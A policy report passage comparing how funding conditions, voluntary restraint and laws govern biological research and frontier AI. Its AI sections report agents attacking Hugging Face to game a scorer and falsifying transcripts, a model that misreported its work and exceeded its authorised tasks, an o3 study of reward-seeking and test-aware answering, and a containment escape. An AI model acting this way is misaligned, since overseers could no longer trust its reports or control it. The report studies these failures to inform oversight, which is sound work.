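The government has since withdrawn much of its support for mRNA vaccines. In May 2025 it cancelled awards to Moderna worth about $766 million for vaccines against pandemic flu. In August the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that it would end 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million, arguing that the vaccines did not protect well against infections like covid and flu. But their main benefit during the pandemic was to prevent serious illness and death. Scientists can also redesign an mRNA vaccine quickly, which matters most when the virus is new.

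His department moved money towards vaccines made from whole viruses, an older method. The six candidates of 2020 showed that it is sensible to have more than one method available, but that is also a reason to keep mRNA. In December 2025 CEPI, an international foundation that funds vaccines, offered Moderna up to $54 million to continue its work on pandemic flu, about 7% of the funding the company had lost.

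Donald Trump was president both when the government paid for the covid vaccines and when it cancelled their successors. Public funding to prepare for rare disasters can therefore be unreliable, even without a change of party. A company that builds a factory for a disease nobody has caught yet depends on a single customer, the government. If the government might stop buying after the next election, the company will want a higher price or a contract that is expensive to cancel.

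### From Asilomar to the grant conditions of 1976

Governments can also use research funding to make scientists more careful. The best-known example began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Berg's group worried that a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

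In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed that precautions should match the estimated danger of each experiment. Researchers would do riskier work in sealed laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments would remain off limits.

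The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. A university that broke them could lose its grants. NIH didn't need a new law and could revise the rules as evidence came in. It relaxed them within a few years, when the modified bacteria proved less dangerous than people had feared. This is close to what Parson recommends for poorly understood technologies, which is to start with strict controls and then adjust them.

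The guidelines did not bind companies that took no public money. Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone but passed none. Many companies followed the rules voluntarily, and the gap mattered less while most of the expertise was in universities. Critics complain that the scientists at Asilomar largely set their own rules and left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda.

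Fifty years later, NIH wants to replace the guidelines. They cover genetically engineered material, so research on a natural disease-causing microbe can fall outside them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy for all biological hazards, with less paperwork for low-risk work. It would also apply to privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money. Each institution would have to send NIH a written promise to comply, which would need NIH's approval and last four years (NIH, 2026). An institution that takes no NIH money would still be free to ignore the policy.

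### Gain-of-function research

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute is about experiments that could make a disease more dangerous. Supporters say the results can help scientists identify which natural viruses to watch and prepare vaccines. Opponents think the benefits are too small to justify the risk that an accident, or someone who copies the published method, will start a pandemic.

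In October 2014, after several embarrassing accidents of its own, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control had potentially been exposed to live anthrax, and somebody had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. A 2017 framework followed the pause (Reason, 2025). Under it, experts reviewed risky proposals before the health department funded them, although they considered only a handful in the first few years. A broader policy came out in 2024.

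On 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. His executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules within 120 days. In it, he accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), NIH promptly withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy. Universities then had to obey the suspension without finished rules to replace the ones they had prepared for.

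The new rules arrived more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a disease spread more easily, if significant harm to society could follow. Earlier policies had relied more on lists of particular organisms. Projects that might meet the definition need approval in several steps:

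1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project could qualify.
2. If it could, a committee at the scientist's institution helps to weigh the risks and benefits and to redesign the experiments so that they stay within the rules.
3. A single national review body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
4. The funding agency decides.

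A scientist who unexpectedly exceeds the permitted limits during a project must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that violates the rules can lose its current funding and up to five years of future funding in the life sciences.

Scientists have a reason to answer "no" at the first step, since "yes" means months of extra work and possibly no grant. The review body may therefore audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. At the full 25%, a scientist who wrongly answered "no" once a year would have a 68% chance of at least one audit within four years. With five years of funding at stake, this might deter most people if the auditors could tell a wrong answer from a reasonable one.

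*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the rules could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the rules are meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. A definition based on risk can cover organisms that a list would miss, but careful scientists may apply it differently.

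The suspension has affected some work that seems unlikely to cause a pandemic. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu, about half of the 40 projects on hold since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept every flagged project on hold until the agency had its own detailed requirements, which were due by 17 November 2026. By then, a scientist whose project turns out to be harmless will have lost well over a year.

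The policy has little control over privately funded research. An institution that receives federal funds must report relevant privately funded work every year, but one that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar checks. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would take a new law. This may matter less than it seems, because there is little profit in making a disease more dangerous, and governments have paid for much of the work. That reasoning doesn't apply to synthetic DNA, which private customers have many good reasons to buy.

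### DNA for customers without grants

Many companies that make DNA to order screen their orders and customers voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this practice to the alarm that followed the first synthesis of a virus in 2002. Private groups then developed the screening software. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the first attempt to make screening a condition of federal research funding.

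Its replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life-science grants will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening systems that a government standards agency has tested. The 2024 framework had relied largely on companies vouching for themselves. The new requirements take full effect in October 2027.

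Conditions on public funding do not cover anyone who buys DNA with private money. A supplier with many university customers will probably get certified and may then screen everybody, but one that sells only to private companies can skip the expense. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, says that screening is costly, delays orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, while a less careful rival may win the sale.

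The gap matters more for deliberate misuse than for accidents. Suppose certified suppliers handle 90% of all orders. If careless customers choose suppliers at random, screening could catch up to 90% of their mistakes, but an attacker will look for a supplier in the other 10%. Terrorists also don't apply for grants, so a condition on grants doesn't bind them.

Closing the gap would take a law. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require every provider to screen its orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter from June 2026, called for such a law. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that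 make DNA.

Stigler would have wondered what the DNA companies stood to gain from compulsory screening. It would burden their cheaper rivals, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture among the risks. But the public would also benefit, since a supplier that doesn't screen undermines everyone else's precautions. Capture would become a bigger worry if the established companies wrote the technical standards and made them too expensive for newcomers to meet.

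American law would not bind a foreign company that sells only to foreign customers. Hopkins expects the size of the American market to help, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell there. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

### When the government pays for the danger

Many people distrust public funding because governments have created some of the dangers they now want to control. NIH helped to pay for the bird flu experiments that started the argument over gain-of-function research. It also funded work on bat coronaviruses, through an American organisation, in Wuhan, the Chinese city where covid was first identified. Nobody has established whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with an infected animal. Wherever the virus came from, officials were wrong to approve research abroad that they could not properly supervise.

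An agency that exists to support science may be too lenient with the projects it likes. The United States recognised a similar conflict in nuclear power in 1974, when it broke up a commission that both promoted and regulated reactors. The new review body for gain-of-function research partly separates oversight from funding, but the funding agencies set it up and still make the final decision.

This history is a good argument against trusting governments to fund research wisely, but not against conditions on funding. If a government funds most of a dangerous activity, it can reduce the danger by ending that funding, which saves money and requires no new powers over private citizens. A sceptic can fairly reply that this only undoes harm the government caused, so it shouldn't count as evidence that policy makes a dangerous technology safer.

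### The trials that came too late

Caution can also cause deaths, as it may have with covid vaccines. Moderna had designed its vaccine by mid-January 2020 and spent most of the next 11 months on testing and production. In the main trials, tens of thousands of volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers waited for enough of them to catch covid in daily life. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, so they need far fewer people and much less time.

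Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed human challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines in March 2020. They compared the risk to young, healthy volunteers with the risk of donating a kidney, which doctors already allow. If each volunteer had a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the chance of any death among 100 volunteers would be about 1%. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part. Lipsitch also wants tighter control of gain-of-function research, which is consistent with his support for these trials because a laboratory accident would endanger people who, unlike the volunteers, had not agreed to the risk.

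Ethics committees had reason to hesitate, because there was no reliable treatment at first and nobody knew the long-term effects of infection, so it was unclear what volunteers would be consenting to. In the United States, these committees get part of their authority from public money, because institutions must have them review federally funded research on people. Congress moved towards that system in 1974, after the public learned that the government's health service had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis so it could study the disease.

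No rule banned challenge trials outright, and the World Health Organization published criteria for ethical ones in May 2020. Britain announced £33.6 million for a challenge programme that October. Researchers infected the first volunteers in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. Of the 34 people whose results they analysed, 18 caught covid and none became seriously ill.

The British researchers needed about five months from the announcement to the first infections. If they had started in April 2020, they could have infected volunteers in September, but they would have needed to find a suitable dose before testing a vaccine. The vaccine test might have produced a result in October, perhaps a month before Pfizer announced its own on 9 November. Regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people.

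An earlier challenge trial would have saved many lives only if governments had also paid for faster production and delivery. Around 350,000 people worldwide were reported to have died of covid in December 2020. If a month's head start had protected people who accounted for a tenth of those deaths, it would have saved about 35,000 lives. But this assumes that the doses would also have been ready a month earlier, and even in December hospitals were struggling to give out the ones they had.

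## AI: whether technical safety measures are enough

Alignment is the proposed technical fix for loss of control over AI, but developers have no test of it as clear as a vaccine trial. A trial can show within months whether a vaccine works, because researchers can observe whether recipients fall ill.

Developers don't yet depend on alignment alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes combining alignment with sandboxes (sealed computing environments), safeguards that block dangerous activity, and monitoring. A company can introduce all of these without waiting for a law.

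### What a laboratory can do faster than a legislature

A large part of the case for leaving safety to engineers is that they can act faster than governments. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response over the following five weeks. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and let each kind of work resume only after checking it. It also expanded its automated monitoring. Staff are supposed to pause the work if the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.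 The US government, by comparison, took 14 months to replace its rules on dangerous pathogen research.

Laboratories also know things that officials don't. Only the developer has a model's unfinished versions and full training records, so outsiders need its cooperation to study either. The investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, thinks companies should manage any safety risks themselves, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

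Companies sometimes have a commercial reason to do technical safety work well. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. It was also better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between the two. Customers don't want an agent that misleads them, so this kind of safety makes the product more attractive. The tests found the fault before the public could use the model, and OpenAI acted without an order from a regulator.

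Twelve companies also put their promises in writing by publishing safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists features that recur in such documents, including schedules for testing and conditions for halting development.

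Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model whose dangerous capabilities reach a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also needs safeguards during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. The leaders can also change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August 2026 they were rewriting it because much of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. A framework that a company can update within weeks is more useful than an obsolete law, but the company can withdraw its commitments just as quickly.

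### Whether training produces the right aims

Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule for a technological fix is that the technology itself must link the problem to the solution, as a vaccine does. A fully aligned model would meet this rule because it would behave as intended even in a badly run company.

It is difficult to produce a model with the right aims because developers can't write them in directly. Instead, they use reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model might learn to do what people intend or whatever the grader rewards. These two outcomes look identical as long as the grader rewards the right things.

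Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then received coding tasks they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

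| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Reversing the documents roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise, but multiplied the late version's by 68. So late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what the grader supposedly rewarded, even though OpenAI's leaders supposedly wanted the opposite.

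It was important to describe both preferences because, if the documents had covered only the grader's, a model that tried to please its users might have inferred that they wanted the same thing. The researchers also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

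The experiment does not show that the models people use today behave this way. It covered coding tasks, the trend was stronger on some than on others, and developers normally add safety training. But that may not solve the problem. If developers penalise a model for lying, it may become more honest in general, or it may learn to avoid only the kind of lie that this grader penalises. Alignment therefore doesn't yet meet the first rule, because training ties a model's behaviour to its score, and the score only approximates what people want.

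### Whether anyone can tell that it worked

The second rule requires clear, uncontroversial criteria for success. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra show that a bad result can be clear enough to act on. A good result is harder to interpret, because a model that has learned to please graders should also do well on safety tests. Højmark and colleagues give hand-picked examples of models that wrote in their reasoning that a scenario was a test and then chose the answer the testers seemed to want.

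Suppose that half of a company's new models have a dangerous fault, and that 95% of sound models and 20% of faulty ones pass its safety tests. A model that passes then has a 17% chance of being faulty. But if faulty models behave well whenever a task looks like a test, so that 90% of them pass, that chance rises to 49%, and the company learns almost nothing from the tests.

Monitoring could help, since a model might behave differently during ordinary work than in testing. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

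The Hugging Face attack shows how far a group of agents can go in pursuit of a score. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. Around 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were working on hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible, and many of the agents tried to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, though as METR understands it, the check the agents were trying to get past did not exist.

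The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. This matters for the second rule because people rely on such records to judge whether an agent behaved well. The incident is poor evidence of how often agents misbehave, since impossible hacking exercises are an unusual task. It is much better evidence that a large group of agents can do serious damage while only trying to get a passing score.

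### A technical core that keeps changing

The third rule favours research that improves an existing, standardised technology. Alignment research partly meets this rule, because the leading companies train their models in broadly similar ways, and a method that works at one may help the others. But the models keep becoming more capable, and a method that worked on one generation may fail on the next.

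A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI has tried to borrow the method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for those industries, because new complexity appears at each level of AI capability.

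The changes may also be getting faster. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) describes a paper on AI's growing role in its own development. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026. Some of that work could improve alignment. But if AI speeds up capabilities and safety research equally, safety researchers will still be behind and will have less time to notice their mistakes.

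If the scores are combined as Almudi and colleagues suggest, a middling score on the third rule can't make up for a poor one on the first. Containment does better on all three rules because a model without internet access can't attack another company online, engineers can test the barrier, and computer security is an established field.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that containment failed again on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access even though OpenAI had tightened its defences. The company has since kept live internet connections out of its frontier training environments and built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also accepts that sandboxes alone are not enough to restrain highly capable models. A technology can therefore do well on all three rules before it is reliable.

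### Three gaps

Technical safety measures could fail to prevent a catastrophe for three separate reasons:

1. The method may not work.
2. A rival may not use it.
3. An aligned system may serve a harmful user.

Only engineers can close the first gap, if anybody can, because a law cannot supply a missing method. Closing it might not be enough, though. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that people could lose control even of a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they could understand. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they therefore want to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would restrain AI rather than solve the technical problem.

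Engineers can narrow the second gap by making safety measures cheaper. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. A company spending $1 billion on such work would therefore have to spend about $200 million more than a rival that did no monitoring. If a better method cut this to $20 million, more companies would presumably adopt it. But a reckless company could still refuse, and a few that refuse can account for most of the remaining danger, as in the earlier example of 20 developers.

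Better alignment may widen the third gap by making models more useful to terrorists. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. CBS News cites two cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. The company had blocked scientists from using its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and had disrupted an Iran-linked group's attempt to generate targeting recommendations for attacks on US naval forces.

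These defences are worth having, but they depend on the developer controlling access. They are much weaker once anybody can download a model's weights, and they don't help if the developer wants to misuse the model. Somebody also has to decide which uses are harmful. A navy choosing targets and the group attacking it may want the same help from a model, and better engineering can't settle which of them should get it.

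Progress on one source of risk may leave most of the total risk in place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 4% from alignment failures at careful companies, 3% from careless rivals and 3% from harmful users, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 9.7% a year. A breakthrough that removed 90% of the first risk would reduce the total only to 6.3%. If the careless rivals also adopted it and their risk fell by the same proportion, the total would be 3.7%, most of it from harmful users.

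### Pauses that no government ordered

The second gap would matter less if companies held back when they saw danger. In 2026 they did so several times.

| Announced or begun | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
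| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

In August, OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the competition argument, that no company will slow down unless its rivals do. OpenAI went ahead with its August pause even though Anthropic, according to Axios, responded to the announcement by saying that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one.

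Anthropic later delayed its own training. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company moved the start from November to January to strengthen security and alignment, and reassigned more than 100 people to safety work. Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using each new model for research on the next model's capabilities. Amodei, its chief executive, said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

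But the pauses were short, and the companies decided for themselves when to end them. Even a sincere company might end a pause too soon. Suppose that each week of a pause costs it $200 million, and that safety work lowers the chance of a serious accident by three percentage points a week for the first two weeks and by one point a week for the next ten. If an accident would cost the company $10 billion, each of the first two weeks saves it $300 million on average, but each later week saves it only $100 million, so it will end the pause after two weeks. If the accident would also cost everybody else $90 billion, each later week is worth $1 billion to society, and the pause should last all twelve weeks.

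AI companies themselves don't claim that voluntary restraint is enough. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports Altman's warning that AI companies lack adequate safeguards for the most capable systems. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants common standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind, but has left open who would enforce them.

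The proposed measure of capability also shows how hard it would be for companies to check on each other. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other tests. A perplexity of ten means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Because OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, outsiders can't verify them.

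Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He wants regulators to be able to block models that lack adequate safeguards. But he thinks people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that he asserts this instead of arguing for it, and that by racing to build the technology carefully, Anthropic also encourages others to race.

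In October 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged staff who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. If many of them did, the companies would lose some of the people most likely to argue for a pause, along with expertise that technical safety work depends on. But regulators and independent evaluators could then hire them. Whether leaving would make AI safer therefore depends partly on whether anyone outside the companies has the power to act on what these people know.

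Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark were among 22 experts who asked policymakers to place outside auditors in AI companies and set "concrete safety requirements", according to PYMNTS. Sacks and other opponents of a slowdown reply that the warnings are exaggerated and that restrictions could let China overtake the United States. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic say some unreleased models have become harder to control. The companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones, but had not announced a general halt.

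METR's work on the Hugging Face attack shows that outside scrutiny is valuable, but weaker when the company under investigation sets the terms. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which shared more than a thousand transcripts and invited them back twice when they had further questions. But OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the later break-in to its own systems, and could remove non-public information from the report. Because there was so much material, the investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though these were often unreliable.

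METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Air crash investigators can look into similar questions without an invitation from the airline.

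## AI: what laws require and what they can reach

METR needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate, but a law can give outsiders a right to information even if the company objects. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three American states passed laws that require frontier AI developers to manage the risk of catastrophe. These laws mostly require companies to assess dangers, write down how they will address them and report what goes wrong. None of the four requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model.

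### Four laws side by side

California passed the first of the state laws in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. Most of the wording also appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
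|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| Calculations used in training | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | Normally more than 10²⁵ |
| Yearly revenue at which the main duties begin | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | No minimum |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
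| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | No, but the European Commission can evaluate models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly sales, or €15 million if that is higher |

A computer doing a billion billion calculations a second would take about three years to reach 10²⁶.

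In each state, a large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to prevent one and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Normally every three months, it must also send officials a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally.

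The state laws count a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The laws cover misuse and loss of control, and their thresholds are far below the scale of the catastrophes this report considers.

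The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, applies these duties to risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

All four laws have gaps. The states' main duties depend on a developer's revenue, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no product could train a frontier model and avoid them. Efficient training can also keep a model below the laws' computing thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that rivalled leading American ones when it came out in late 2024, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. California's technology department must recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

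None of the laws prohibits companies from publishing a model's weights. The European Commission can order a company to recall a model from the market, but a recall does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

### Promises and audits

The state laws don't set a safety standard. California's bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). A company risks a fine for breaking the framework it publishes, but not for publishing a weak one, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. It can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

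Disclosure is still useful. OpenAI complained after its pause that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and published frameworks help to show whether they do. The frameworks could also matter in court, where a company that ignored its own framework before an accident would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

California and Illinois also protect safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. New York's law has no such protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

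Illinois goes further than the other states by requiring audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including material the company has removed from its public documents. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. OpenAI could exclude its own break-in from METR's investigation, but a company will find it harder to keep relevant records from an Illinois auditor.

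The auditor, however, checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. A company could pass with a poor framework and a dangerous model. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. This is a milder version of the conflict of interest at Boeing, where company employees approved its designs on the regulator's behalf.

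### What the fines are worth

California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.1% of the smallest property loss that its law counts as catastrophic. A company with yearly sales of $20 billion takes in that much every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million, which is enough to matter to its managers but only 0.06% of the cost of a trillion-dollar disaster.

The fines are meant to punish companies that fail to publish, report or tell the truth, not to pay for disasters, and a state can seek them before anybody is hurt. But they need to be large enough to affect a company's decisions. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $50 million in lost business. The company would still save money by not reporting if it were certain to be caught and fined $1 million, but not if it faced a 50% chance of a $600 million fine.

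A company that faithfully followed a weak framework and then caused a catastrophe would owe nothing under SB 53. Its victims could sue under other laws, but it might be judgment-proof. The EU has meanwhile shelved a plan for liability rules that would have made it easier to hold AI companies responsible for harm, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

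### Incidents that hurt nobody

Aviation became safer partly because people reported failures that did no harm. The state AI laws require few such reports. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. The only kind of near miss that clearly qualifies is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

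The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody. Their falsified transcripts might have made the attack reportable under SB 53, but a company could argue that the risk of a catastrophe had not materially increased. An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents of this kind. The Assembly committee lists this narrowing among the changes lawmakers made to satisfy the bill's opponents.

The state laws do at least clearly apply inside a company. A framework must address the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use, even if the model is never released. But the regular reports are confidential, so the public would learn little from them. And a company that shelves a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, never has to publish the risk summary that a release would require.

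### Whether European law reaches a test

The European Commission has much stronger powers than the states, but people disagree about whether it can use them on a model that is still being tested. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Testing "in real world conditions" is not exempt, but that phrase normally refers to a planned trial, and it is unclear whether it also covers a model that escaped from a sealed environment.

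*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a disagreement over whether the EU's AI Act covers models before their release. The European Commission holds that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, say that the rules do not cover research, testing or development. A Commission spokesman replied that the Commission can enforce the rules from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

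The Commission's reading is most convincing for a model that the company later sells, because nobody can assess a model's risks properly by starting on the day of its release. A duty to assess those risks therefore has to cover development. The reading is much less convincing for a model that the company never releases. This weakness could matter more if companies keep their most capable models for internal use, as some have discussed.

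The available remedies also suit products better than experiments. Withdrawing a model from the market achieves nothing if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, adds that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and is using another. He suggests that regulators could restrict models' internet access until the company fixes the problem.

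### Enforcement so far

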